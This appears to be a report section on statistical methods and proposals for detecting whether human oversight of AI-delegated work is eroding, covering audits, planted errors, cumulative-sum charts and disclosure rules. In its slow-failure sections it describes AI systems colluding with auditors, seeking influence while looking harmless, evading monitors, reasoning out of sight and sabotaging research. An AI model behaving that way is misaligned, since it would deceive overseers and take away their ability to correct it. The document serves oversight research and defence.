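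Skip-lot sampling works only if past batches are a good guide to the next one. Boarnet and Powell (2025), in *Confidence-Based Skip-Lot Sampling*, simulated the method for US Army ammunition. When quality was good and stable, a plan with *i* = 6 and *f* = 0.1 cut testing by 87% and let no bad batches through. When quality varied unpredictably, the same plan accepted 80% of the bad batches, compared with 30% when inspectors tested every batch. Their own method, which gives older results less weight, also accepted most of the bad batches in that case. They advise against skipping any batches if letting more bad ones through could seriously harm users.

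Other authorities have similar limits. DLA Troop Support, which buys supplies for the US armed forces, does not allow skip-lot inspection for examinations of sealed pouches that cover critical defects. A company could similarly let small changes to an internal tool qualify for lighter review, while people still check every change to its payment system.

### Why a new AI model should reset the record

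ISO intends its method for goods that one producer makes with one production process, so inspectors apply it separately to each producer and process. A new AI model is in effect a new production process, so the old model's record shouldn't count toward it. The same applies to a major change in the agents' instructions, tools or type of task.

In the example, suppose the team has earned lighter checking with a model whose changes are faulty 1% of the time, then switches to one whose changes are faulty 5% of the time. The auditors check only one batch in five, and a bad batch fails inspection 46% of the time, so the first failure would come after about 11 weeks on average. By then, about 400 extra faulty changes would have entered use. If the team had reset the record and checked every batch, the first failure would have come after about two weeks, with about 50 extra faulty changes.

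If the team reset the record for each new model, and a new model arrived every eight weeks, it would spend at least six of those weeks checking every batch, even though most new models are probably better than the old ones. The team could shorten this period by having the new model redo a sample of recent tasks before the switch.

Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, propose a method that doesn't assume stable quality. Each AI decision comes with a confidence score, from the model itself or from a separate AI checker. An auditor examines every decision that scores below a threshold and a small random share of the rest. The method then adjusts the threshold each time the auditor finds an error:

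change in threshold = η × (1 − π − α) / π

Here π is the probability that the decision would be audited, α is the share of errors the organisation is willing to leave unaudited, and η sets the size of the steps. Suppose α is 10% and auditors spot-check 5% of the confident decisions. An error in a decision below the threshold, where every decision is audited (π = 1), lowers the threshold by 0.1η, so auditors check slightly fewer decisions. An error found in a spot check raises the threshold by 17η, because it represents about 20 errors among the confident decisions, and auditors will have missed most of them.

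Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected share of errors left unaudited stays within (1/η + 1/γ) / n of the target, where γ is the spot-check rate and n is the expected number of errors. With η at 0.1 and γ at 5%, the margin is 3 percentage points when 1,000 errors are expected, but 60 points when 50 are expected. The guarantee holds even if the AI changes, so the method suits AI better than skip-lot sampling, but it is useful only where errors are common enough.

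All of these methods depend on auditors recognising faults. Gibbs and colleagues assume that auditors correct every error they examine. If auditors missed 40% of those errors, 46% of all errors would escape instead of 10%. Skip-lot sampling has the same weakness, because the AI looks more trustworthy when auditors miss its faults. If 5% of changes were faulty but auditors recognised only one fault in five, batches would pass as often as if 1% were faulty, and the rule would require auditors to check only about a fifth of the batches.

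### Signs that separate the two readings

The most useful indicators are those that would move differently depending on whether people had good reason to check less:

| Indicator | If the AI has earned lighter review | If oversight is eroding | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault rate in random audits of accepted work | Steady or falling | Rising | Auditors may miss the same faults as reviewers |
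| Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Steady | Falling | The planted errors may be too easy or too familiar |
| Detection lag, for work of the same age | Steady or shorter | Longer | Better AI may leave only the errors that are hardest to find |
| Reviewers' accuracy on test items with known answers | Steady | Falling if they have lost skill, steady if they have only stopped reading | People try harder in a test |
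| Where review has fallen most | Low-stakes work | Everywhere, or wherever work is longest and hardest to read | Harmless-looking work can matter a lot |
| Review after a serious failure | Rises until the record is clean again | Hardly changes, or soon falls back | The failure may have had nothing to do with review |

Some evidence suggests that people review less where stakes are low. Agarwal and colleagues found that teams skipped review much more often for agents' tests than for their bug fixes. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets Claude work without approval on all of his own code, but reads each review that Claude writes of other people's changes. Anthropic chose this example to promote its product, though, and many users may be less careful.

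The audit fault rate and the planted-error result are the most informative pair of measures. If both are good, the organisation has strong evidence that lighter checking of the current AI is justified, even if comments and interventions have halved. If accepted work contains more faults and reviewers catch fewer planted errors, oversight is eroding, no matter how many changes people approve.

When the fault rate holds steady while the detection rate falls, both readings are partly true. In the example from the first section, 50 of a team's 1,000 monthly outputs are faulty and 26 of those escape. Suppose a better model makes only 30 faulty outputs, but the team now reviews half of its work and catches 30% of the errors in that half. About 26 faulty outputs still escape, so an audit would show no change. But the team has lost most of its protection, and if the next model again made 50 faulty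 outputs, about 43 would escape.

Anthropic's data on permission requests seem to fit this pattern. Most of the commands Claude asks to run are probably harmless, so users who approve nearly all of them are usually right. But the testers missed most of the dangerous ones. A user could approve requests for months without a bad result and wrongly conclude that they would notice a dangerous one.

If the fault rate rises while reviewers still catch as many planted errors, the reviewers are probably as good as before. Too little of the work may be reaching them, or the AI may be making mistakes unlike the planted ones. The organisation could find out which by comparing audit results for reviewed and unreviewed work of similar difficulty, and it should increase checking while it investigates.

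Fewer interventions, longer runs, faster approvals and fewer reported bugs fit both earned trust and eroding oversight, so seeing them all together doesn't settle which is happening. Detection lag is also weak evidence by itself, because errors can take longer to find either when people look less or when the easy errors are gone.

Good results from audits and planted-error tests can still mislead if auditors and reviewers rely on the same AI model and that model also helped choose the planted errors.

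## Whether the indicators would warn of a slow failure in time

Audits and planted errors can distinguish earned trust from eroding oversight only after enough results have come in. In a slow failure, where harm builds up unnoticed, those results must also come in before the damage becomes hard to reverse. Whether they do depends on which indicator changes first and how long that change takes to stand out from chance.

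### What people would see first

The best-known account of slow failure is *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. It starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. A system can learn by trial and error to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because it can observe which arguments work, but it can't learn that way to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants.

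Christiano expects AI to widen this difference. People would give AI systems measurable stand-ins for what they want, and correct the stand-ins when they went wrong. Eventually the corrections would become too complicated for human reasoning, and people would leave them to AI too. Many people would grow richer for a while, and there might be no moment when everyone agreed that things had gone off course. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* summarises this as an erosion of people's ability to measure whether they are getting what they want.

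If Christiano is right, the measures that AI systems are trained or rewarded to improve would keep improving. The first sign of trouble would be a widening gap between those measures and ones that nobody optimises. For example, delegated work would pass tests as often as before, but random audits would find more faults in accepted work.

Christiano's later *Another (outer) alignment failure story* describes how checking might break down. Early on, an automated factory colludes with its auditors to report excellent quarterly results that match no real revenue. People respond by penalising figures that later turn out to be false, auditing the auditors and adding more cameras. These repairs work, but people gradually stop understanding what the factories do and judge them only by results. Eventually the checks fail without leaving a trace in any report. An organisation following this path would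 first see corrections to past audits, then a growing share of work that its auditors couldn't judge, and finally nothing unusual. The story isn't a forecast, since it assumes alignment is somewhat harder than Christiano expects.

The second half of the 2019 essay describes AI systems that seek influence. They would gain it by being useful and looking harmless, and would stop cooperating only when people could no longer recover from the failure. This theory predicts good results on every indicator, so such results can't count against it. Small incidents might give a warning, but if people fixed each one promptly, they might never see one alarming enough to change their plans.

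*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control even if none of the work done by AI is faulty. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and customers. In the United States, for example, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI replaces most of that labour, institutions will have less reason to look after people. Companies that keep strict human oversight may also lose out to those that give AI more control.

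In a slow failure, review coverage, review depth and staff understanding would fall first, and the fault rate might never rise. Economic growth could hide the change. The most direct evidence would be labour's share of national income and the share of important decisions that people still make, but company review records contain neither.

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* gives reasons to doubt that the first half of Christiano's essay is likely enough to worry about, but does not call them decisive. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI progress continues without interruption. If progress slowed, human checking would have time to catch up.

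### How long an alarm takes

Suppose an organisation audits 50 accepted outputs a month, chosen at random. About 2% have been faulty, and it wants to know if that rate doubles to 4% because more errors are escaping review. It will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real doubling. The number of audits it needs is:

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

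Here p₀ is the old fault rate, p₁ is the new one, and 1.645 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection. The formula gives about 390 audits, which would take roughly eight months. The organisation would raise the alarm if 13 or more of the 390 outputs were faulty, since it would expect about 8 at the old rate and 16 at the new one.

AI systems change a lot in eight months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person, and counts AI as able to complete a task if it succeeds half the time. By the time the alarm sounded, this length would have more than quadrupled. The audited outputs would be four months old on average, so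 the alarm would mostly be about agents that the organisation had already replaced.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, although the task lengths were much less certain. Performance at work may be improving more slowly. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with data from inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that the tasks AI can handle there are far shorter than predicted and, at OpenAI, are also growing more slowly than predicted. The organisation's agents might therefore have changed less by the time of the alarm, but they would still have changed.

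Eight months is also optimistic. The test misses a doubled fault rate about one time in five, and the organisation then has to wait for another batch of 390 audits, so the average wait is about ten months. The calculation also assumes the organisation knows the old fault rate exactly. If it has to estimate that rate from a sample, it needs about 900 audits from before the change and 900 from after it, and collecting the later 900 alone would take 18 months.

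Gradual change is even harder to notice. Suppose the fault rate starts at 2% and rises by a fifth each year, which would double it in about four years. Managers who compare each year only with the one before would need about 8,000 audits to notice the first year's rise to 2.4%. They should therefore keep the original rate as the baseline, because resetting it every year would make a slow failure very hard to detect.

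EleutherAI, a research group, has estimated how much time there might be to notice a slow failure when AI systems build their successors. Its model divides the AI work of building new systems into cooperative work, which helps people oversee and correct future systems, and uncooperative work, which makes that harder. In the median failing path, uncooperative work reaches 20% of the total about 1.4 years after AI starts contributing as much as people do. In the fastest failures, it takes about five months.

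An audit like the one above might give a warning on the median path but not on the fastest. Observed misbehaviour usually rises with actual misbehaviour, so it gives some warning, but EleutherAI found that every good path has a bad path that looks almost the same. Because many of the model's inputs are rough guesses, the five-month figure is not a forecast, but it suggests that failure could happen before a slow audit detects it.

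### Cumulative-sum charts and larger samples

An organisation doesn't have to wait for a full batch of audits before looking at the results. A cumulative-sum chart, which manufacturers use to notice small but lasting changes in quality, adds up the evidence as it arrives:

new total = old total + faults found this month − 1.5, but never below 0

The 1.5 is halfway between the one fault a month the organisation expects at the old rate and the two it expects after a doubling. In ordinary months the total stays near zero. If the fault rate rises, the total tends to climb, and the organisation raises the alarm when it reaches a chosen limit, here 4:

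| Month after the doubling | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found in 50 audits | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Running total | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 | **4** |

None of these months looks alarming alone, since even at the old rate the organisation would find three or more faults in about one month in 13. With a limit of 4, the chart takes about seven and a half months on average to detect a doubling, compared with ten for the batch test, and gives a false alarm about once in 11 years. With a limit of 3, the average wait is under six months, but false alarms come about every four and a half years. The lower limit is probably better, because a false alarm leads only to some extra audits.

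The chart gets more out of each audit, but a much shorter wait requires more audits or a measure that changes more visibly. This is how long the batch test would need for different changes:

| Change to notice | Audits needed | Wait at 50 a month | Wait at 200 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults rise from 2% to 4% | 390 | 8 months | 2 months |
| Faults rise from 2% to 8% | 60 | 5 weeks | 9 days |
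| Minor faults rise from 20% to 40% | 30 | 18 days | 4 days |
| Severe faults rise from 0.1% to 0.2% | 8,000 | 13 years | 3 years |

At two hours each, 200 audits a month would occupy two or three people, which a large company could easily afford. Ten organisations that use the same AI model and audit 50 outputs a month each could also pool their results and reach 390 audits in less than a month.

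Counting minor faults takes less effort, but it helps only if they come from the same weaknesses as the serious ones. Refineries learned this from relying on injury rates, which were a poor guide to the risk of a major accident.

### When the average hides the worst faults

The overall fault rate can fall while the work becomes more dangerous. Suppose 1.9% of outputs contain an ordinary fault and 0.1% a severe one. A new model cuts ordinary faults to 1% but raises severe ones to 0.4%. The total falls from 2% to 1.4%, so a chart of all faults would show an improvement even though severe faults had become four times as common.

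Reporting severe faults separately prevents a misleading overall picture, but the warning still comes late. Auditing high-stakes work more heavily and counting near misses can shorten the delay, but neither is enough if a single missed fault would be catastrophic.

### When auditors can't recognise the faults

Every calculation above assumes that auditors recognise the faulty outputs they check. Suppose the true fault rate doubles from 2% to 4%, but the new faults are subtler, so the share auditors recognise falls from 80% to 40%. They would report a fault rate of 1.6% both before and after, and no chart or sample size would detect the change.

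Auditors who rely on AI may share its blind spots, and training can pass a blind spot from one AI system to another. In some training, one AI system grades another's answers, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that this works even when both start from the same model. The grader would not mark an answer down for a fault that neither system recognises.

Test items with known answers would reveal a slow failure only for familiar kinds of fault. Auditors have also been able to read the reasoning models write down as they work, but *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. An earlier report from the institute, led by Taylor and published in May, recommended that developers forecast whether the properties their oversight relies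 on will last. Such a forecast could give an earlier warning than an audit, because developers would know that a method was about to stop working before it began to miss faults.

Some faults become clear even if nobody could have judged the work in advance, as when a bridge design fails, a forecast turns out wrong or a drug does nothing in a trial. Most practical errors eventually show up this way, but it may happen far too late. If results take two years to arrive and the task-length trend continues, AI will by then complete tasks about a hundred times longer than when it did the work. Some errors never produce a clear outcome. For example, a company that picks a mediocre research direction may never learn what the better one would have found.

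Other tasks have answers that a machine can check, such as a mathematical proof or a program with a precise specification. AI has improved fastest on these tasks because developers can train it against the check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that the acceleration it measured is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where correctness is easy to verify. This is reassuring because checking can also grow in many of the areas where AI work is growing rapidly, but a good record on these tasks is weak evidence about tasks that are harder to check.

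METR's recent tests suggest that people can still judge at least some of the work that no program can score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. If the staff began to accept many such designs, METR would have to find out whether the models had improved or the staff had become easier to convince. The only firm test would be whether the evaluations later proved useful.

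EleutherAI also recommends re-auditing old models with newer methods. The difference between the two results gives a delayed estimate of what the first audit missed. EleutherAI's model predicted that newer methods would find more misbehaviour in the same AI system, and Anthropic's published model reports supported this. Organisations could do the same with ordinary delegated work if they kept a random sample of old outputs and the records behind them. If new methods stopped finding new faults in old work, this would be some reason to think the audits were nearly complete, provided the methods were still improving.

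### When a warning changes nothing

An alarm is useful only if someone responds. BP's managers had direct warnings before the Texas City explosion. In Christiano's later story, people are frightened but can't slow down without falling behind rival countries. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure on companies, where a manager who responds to an alarm by adding reviewers would take on costs that competitors don't have.

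People may also start to ignore the warnings. In the same story, people train AI watchdogs to look for danger, and the watchdogs can always find something frightening, so their warnings become meaningless. Something similar could happen with indicators designed in good faith. If an organisation tracks 20 unrelated indicators and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm every quarter, at least one will go off in about two quarters out of three. A few indicators with agreed consequences would probably work better, and rules can set their trigger levels in advance.

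Warnings still have some effect without a regulator or an agreement between competitors. EleutherAI argues that information about where AI is heading can spread freely, and that customers, employees and governments can each act on it. OpenAI paused some training after agents compromised its research systems, but that was a response to visible harm. An organisation can much more easily put off dealing with a fault rate that has crept from 2% to 4%, especially when it is shipping more than ever.

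### Which slow failures the indicators could catch

| Slow failure | Would the indicators show it in time? |
|---|---|
| Reviewers stop reading, and mistakes that experts can recognise build up | Probably, within months, through planted errors and random audits |
| Measured results improve while the quality that matters slips | Probably, if auditors judge the work independently of those results |
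| Severe faults become more common but stay rare | Only if near misses become more common too |
| Work becomes too hard for anyone to judge | Partly. A rising share of "can't tell" verdicts shows that checking is failing, but not whether the work is bad |
| The work is good, but people lose understanding and influence | Partly. Coverage and comprehension audits show it within an organisation, but not across an economy |
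| AI systems behave well until they no longer need to | No, unless early incidents give them away |

The first two failures are also the most likely to affect ordinary organisations soon, so the indicators are worth having even though they would miss the worst cases. But an organisation that starts auditing only once it is worried has no earlier fault rate to compare with. At 50 audits a month, building a reliable baseline takes about 18 months, and in that time the length of the tasks AI can complete would double five times.

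## Proposals for measuring and publicly reporting delegation and review

Several groups have proposed figures that AI companies should collect now, because a company can't create a baseline for its oversight after it starts to worry. Some would stay inside the company, while the more controversial proposals would send others to regulators or the public.

### Six measures of oversight in AI research

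The most detailed scheme comes from Chan and colleagues, who propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and what effects this has. Six of them bear directly on oversight:

| Measure | What it records | Feasibility | Sensitivity | Who would collect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of oversight systems | Share of staged sabotage attempts by an AI that the company's safeguards catch | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | Not assigned |
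| AI in high-stakes decisions | Staff answers about AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run, and how people oversaw it | Low to moderate | High | Companies, with surveys from third parties and confidential reports to governments |
| Researchers' time | Share of time that staff spend on each activity, including reviewing AI output | Moderate | Low to moderate | Companies, with software from third parties |
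| Defects by level of review | Share of AI outputs with defects, and how long the defects took to find | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Companies |
| Subversion incidents | Number and severity of real attempts by AI to undermine research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Companies, with confidential reports to governments |
| Permission lists | Actions that AI may take, and the approval each one needs | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Companies |

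One proposal is a survey in which staff record, for each high-stakes decision, whether AI proposed the options, analysed the data, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged. A company could add these questions to the forms it already uses to approve training runs. Chan and colleagues list the survey among the easiest places to start, but rate its feasibility only low to moderate because the company must first define which decisions count as high-stakes. Staff might also play down AI's part to protect their reputations.

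The survey could reveal influence that usage data miss. OpenAI reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text its research agents produce, but a recommendation that changes a company's plans may be only a paragraph long.

The time measure would use software that classifies what is on a researcher's screen. It could show whether review time is growing as fast as the agents' output, but not how hard anyone was concentrating.

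Tracking defects by level of review would measure the oversight gap most directly, but it would also take the most work. A company would have to label which parts of each output AI wrote, then follow random samples of code changes, data analyses and logs of training runs to see what went wrong. If its quality checks catch people's mistakes more reliably than AI mistakes, the AI work will look better than it is.

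Incident counts are hard to interpret alone, but a company could estimate the total number of incidents by dividing the number it detects by the share of staged attempts its safeguards catch, as it can with planted errors. The estimate would be rough, because an AI that misbehaves without instructions may be easier or harder to catch than one that researchers have told to misbehave.

Permission lists are the easiest of the six to report, because companies already decide what their agents may do. But a list showing that a command requires human approval is not very informative if people approve almost everything, as Claude Code's testers did.

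### Signs of human attention

Bodkin and colleagues propose five kinds of measure that could help auditors decide which work to examine:

- **Specification:** how concrete people's instructions to agents are, and how people maintain or change them
- **Interaction depth:** how much people question, investigate and redirect what agents do
- **Inspection:** how often and for how long people look at agents' output
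- **Documentation:** how complete and accurate it is, and how much people revise it
- **Review:** how often people review agents' code, how quickly, and with how many comments

These measures would be useful if companies stop reviewing code line by line and find other ways to understand it, because review coverage would then fall even if understanding didn't. So far Bodkin and colleagues have collected only the review figures, which come from public projects. Most of the other measures need companies' transcripts of their staff working with agents. Anthropic and OpenAI already use AI to classify such sessions, so the analysis looks feasible.

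The measures could easily change for harmless reasons. An engineer who writes precise instructions may need to redirect the agent less, so specification would improve while interaction depth fell. Bodkin and colleagues suggest comparing the measures with the results of comprehension audits. Until someone does, it will be unclear which of the five are good signs of understanding.

### A minimum level of understanding

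Neither group sets a level at which human attention becomes too low. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, argue that every job has one. They call it the Cognitive Integrity Threshold, and define it as the least understanding a person must keep in order to oversee AI work meaningfully. It consists of three abilities, and being strong in one doesn't make up for lacking another:

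- **Verification:** finding unsupported steps or contradictions in an output that reads well
- **Reconstruction:** rebuilding the reasoning under time pressure when the AI gets something wrong
- **Boundary awareness:** recognising when evidence is missing or the risk is too high, and passing the decision to someone else

Employers would periodically test whether workers have these abilities without AI help. An engineer might diagnose a planted bug, and a doctor might review a patient's chart for planted errors. Neither would need every manual skill of the job. The engineer could forget the exact syntax of a programming language but would have to explain how the program can fail.

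If staff fall below the threshold, Lin and colleagues propose that the employer redesign the work so that people engage with it more, change the role (for example by adding a second reviewer), or give responsibility to a team that does understand the work. They also argue that when a job makes real oversight impossible, the people who designed the job should be accountable for mistakes, instead of the person who signed off.

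Lin and colleagues expect oversight to collapse abruptly, because the loss of understanding goes unnoticed while the AI works well and shows only when something unusual happens. If they are right, a chart of comments or review times would give little warning, and tests without AI would be essential. But they argue for a threshold without estimating it or reporting an experiment that locates it. Detection rates in experiments vary so much between tasks that a single sharp threshold seems unlikely. An employer could still set a minimum detection rate, as airports do when they retrain security officers whose hit rate is too low.

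### Whether the monitoring itself still works

Companies also rely on software to watch their agents, and that software could stop working as AI changes. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from the UK's AI Security Institute, and identified more than twenty ways current methods could degrade. For example, monitors often read the reasoning that models write down, but future models might reason entirely in internal states that people can't read.

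They recommend that developers state which properties of their AI each safety claim relies on and measure those properties repeatedly. These include how much a model can work out without writing anything down, how well it can evade monitors, and whether its internal representations shift during training, which could make tools for reading them less effective. Repeated measurements would also support the forecasts that Taylor and colleagues recommend.

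Developers should also avoid training models on the most informative and fragile signals. If training rewards a model for reasoning that looks harmless, the reasoning may come to look harmless whatever the model does, and so stop being an independent check. They should also keep logs detailed enough to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour.

Taylor considers today's oversight fairly good because people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately misbehave. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* warns that a decline could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the relevant properties. Its recommendations mostly concern AI systems rather than the people who check their work. A developer could follow all of them without knowing whether its staff read what the agents produce.

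### How the proposals compare

| What it counts | Proposed by | Who holds the data | Has anyone tried it? | Trigger level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged sabotage that safeguards catch | Chan and colleagues | AI companies | Partly, since companies run similar tests | None |
| AI's part in decisions, researchers' time, permissions | Chan and colleagues | AI companies | Companies still need the surveys, software and lists | None |
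| Defects by level of review, and subversion incidents | Chan and colleagues | AI companies | Partly, since companies have published individual incidents | None |
| Human code review | Bodkin and colleagues | Anyone for public projects, otherwise companies | Yes, in public projects of 224 organisations | None |
| Specification, interaction depth, inspection, documentation | Bodkin and colleagues | AI companies, mostly in transcripts | No | None |
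| Ability to verify, reconstruct and recognise limits without AI | Lin and colleagues | Employers | Separate tests exist, but not the full scheme | Yes in principle, but no number |
| Properties of AI that monitoring relies on | Taylor and colleagues | AI developers, and outside testers for some | Partly, including by the institute itself | Depends on each developer's safety claims |

The lack of trigger levels in Chan's measures is a serious weakness, because a company could publish every figure and still have no point at which it must act. Bodkin and colleagues make this criticism, which is one reason they prefer a pass-or-fail audit. A company could also set its own tolerances in advance, as HSE advises chemical plants to do.

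### What AI companies have offered to disclose

OpenAI wants the law to require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems that then do the same. It cites its June blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), as the source of the proposal. When OpenAI published its own figures in September, a member of its team asked other AI companies to publish theirs.

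In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, sets out the company's wider position. Lehane calls for mandatory national rules on testing, independent assessment and incident reporting, as well as shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement. Developers would have to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour and promptly notify any organisation whose systems a model broke into.

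Such tracking would show how much AI speeds up research, but not necessarily how well people check the AI's work. OpenAI's figures include how often people intervene in agents' work, but not what share of that work people reviewed. If a law required the same measures, companies could comply without calculating that share.

In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), New York Assemblymember Alex Bores accuses OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. Lehane says OpenAI has supported the independent audits in the Massachusetts legislation and now backs some California bills it hadn't endorsed earlier. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI changed its position or supported a weaker version of the audits.

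Anthropic's plan relies more on outsiders. The company has promised outside evaluators employee-like access, and Bodkin and colleagues note that it wants governments to require such access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

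Evaluators with that much access could calculate review coverage from the original records and plant errors themselves, which would be more reliable than trusting a company's summary. The waiting period could also be long enough to test whether staff can recognise the new model's mistakes. But the rules would have to make these checks part of the evaluators' job.

### What the law requires

Some rules apply only when a company releases a model to the public. Bodkin and colleagues point out that these rules don't address the risks of automated AI research, because companies use new models internally before releasing them, and several recent incidents involved models that the public couldn't use.

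California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of this risk, normally every three months. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* describes an analysis that found no publicly named person or role responsible for these duties at the companies, though the companies may have assigned them privately.

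New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

The EU's AI Act has the most to say about human overseers. Under Article 14, companies must design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits. Bodkin and colleagues note that the article doesn't specify how much understanding is enough. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes two ways to test compliance:

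- With a checklist, an assessor confirms, for example, that overseers have had training, know that people tend to trust AI too much, and have a stop button.
- With a performance test, overseers monitor a system for a set time while researchers record how many wrong outputs they notice and whether they correctly override them.

Only the performance test would produce a detection rate. The checklist is cheaper, but a company could pass it even if its overseers missed most errors.

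Article 14 wouldn't normally apply to an AI company's own research agents. The Act has separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, whose developers must assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to write a risk-management framework and send reports on their models to the European Commission.

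All of these duties call for descriptions, risk assessments or incident reports, but none requires a company to state what share of its AI work people review or how many errors the reviewers catch. Regulators could still ask for these figures as evidence. For example, if a company's SB 53 summary relied on human review to keep internal risk low, the reviewers' detection rate would be an obvious figure to request.

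### Arguments over disclosure

Companies are unlikely to measure oversight well unless someone expects them to. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that developers largely judge agents by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat human oversight separately. Public review figures would let customers and governments compare companies on both performance and oversight, though there are several objections to publishing them.

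**Trade secrets.** Answers about high-stakes decisions could reveal a company's strategy, and detailed results of sabotage tests could show attackers which methods work. Publishing only the overall share of attempts caught would avoid most of this. Defect figures are sensitive because, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, they could expose poor oversight and raise safety concerns. That would embarrass the company, but it is also why the public would want the figures. A general right to withhold confidential material can go too far, as when Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

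Companies' figures may not be comparable, because one company might count a quick glance as a review while another counts only a detailed examination. Public data on code review already have this problem. Studies report that anywhere from 12% to 61% of agents' changes had no review. NIST (2026) finds that even the shared terminology for monitoring deployed AI is still at an early stage. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, similarly criticizes OpenAI's blueprint because its main requirements depend on methods that don't exist yet, including measures of recursive self-improvement and loss of control.

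The lack of agreed definitions is a good reason not to rank companies yet, but a weaker reason to withhold the figures. A company that keeps its own definitions fixed can still show whether its checking is getting better or worse. Companies would also have more reason to agree on definitions if they had to publish figures.

Chan and colleagues expect companies to volunteer good results and omit weak ones. A company might also understate how much it has automated, for fear of government intervention. A legal requirement to report would stop companies from staying silent, but they could still choose definitions that make their results look better. Regulators could set the definitions before anyone collects data, or outside organisations could collect the data using the same method for every company, as Chan and colleagues suggest.

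**Staff privacy.** Software that monitors researchers' screens or their conversations with agents could also reveal who is slow or struggling. Reporting results only for large groups would help, and an outside collector could withhold individual records from managers. Privacy is much less of a concern with planted errors or audits of finished work, which don't require constant monitoring of staff.

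**Burden on smaller firms.** Lehane argues that safety requirements should apply to the handful of well-resourced companies with the most capable models, and not to startups. The time needed for measurement supports this exemption. An audit needs about as many samples in a small firm as in a large one, so 200 audits at two hours each would take more than 4% of a five-person firm's working year, but less than 0.01% of a 5,000-person company's. The exemption would leave out most organisations that delegate work to AI, including many where reviewers may have stopped reading the work. For exempt organisations, private measurement is probably enough unless their mistakes could seriously harm outsiders.

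### Confidential reports and industry totals

Chan and colleagues propose a compromise in which companies report sensitive figures confidentially to governments, which could then publish industry-wide totals. They name four candidates: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, how companies divide their computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to computing. The last two measure automation more than oversight. The list also omits another of their measures, defects by level of review, which would be the most useful for judging whether checking works.

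California already has a similar system for incidents. Developers report them to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which from 2027 must publish yearly reports of anonymised, combined information. A federal scheme could use the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes making CAISI the US government's main institution for the safety of the most capable AI.

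Industry-wide figures can hide the company that most needs attention. Suppose four companies each accept 100,000 AI-written changes a year and review 80% of them, while a fifth accepts 600,000 and reviews 20%. The average of the five companies' review rates is 68%, which might look acceptable, but only 44% of all the changes are reviewed. Publishing both figures would show that at least one large company reviews much less than the others, without naming it.

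With so few companies, totals may not keep individual figures secret either. If only two report, each can subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's. Regulators could instead publish how many companies fell below a set level, such as "one of five reviewed less than half of its AI-written changes". This would protect most of the detail, but the current proposals don't set any such levels. As a start, each company could set its own level in advance and report it to the regulator, which would challenge levels that were too lax and publish the number of breaches.

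Confidential reporting also makes the public depend on the regulator, which would need enough expert staff to question the figures and the power to act on them. Evaluators inside the companies could check the figures against the original records before they reach the regulator. That would deal with selective reporting better than publication alone, because outsiders can't tell from a published percentage whether a company calculated it honestly.
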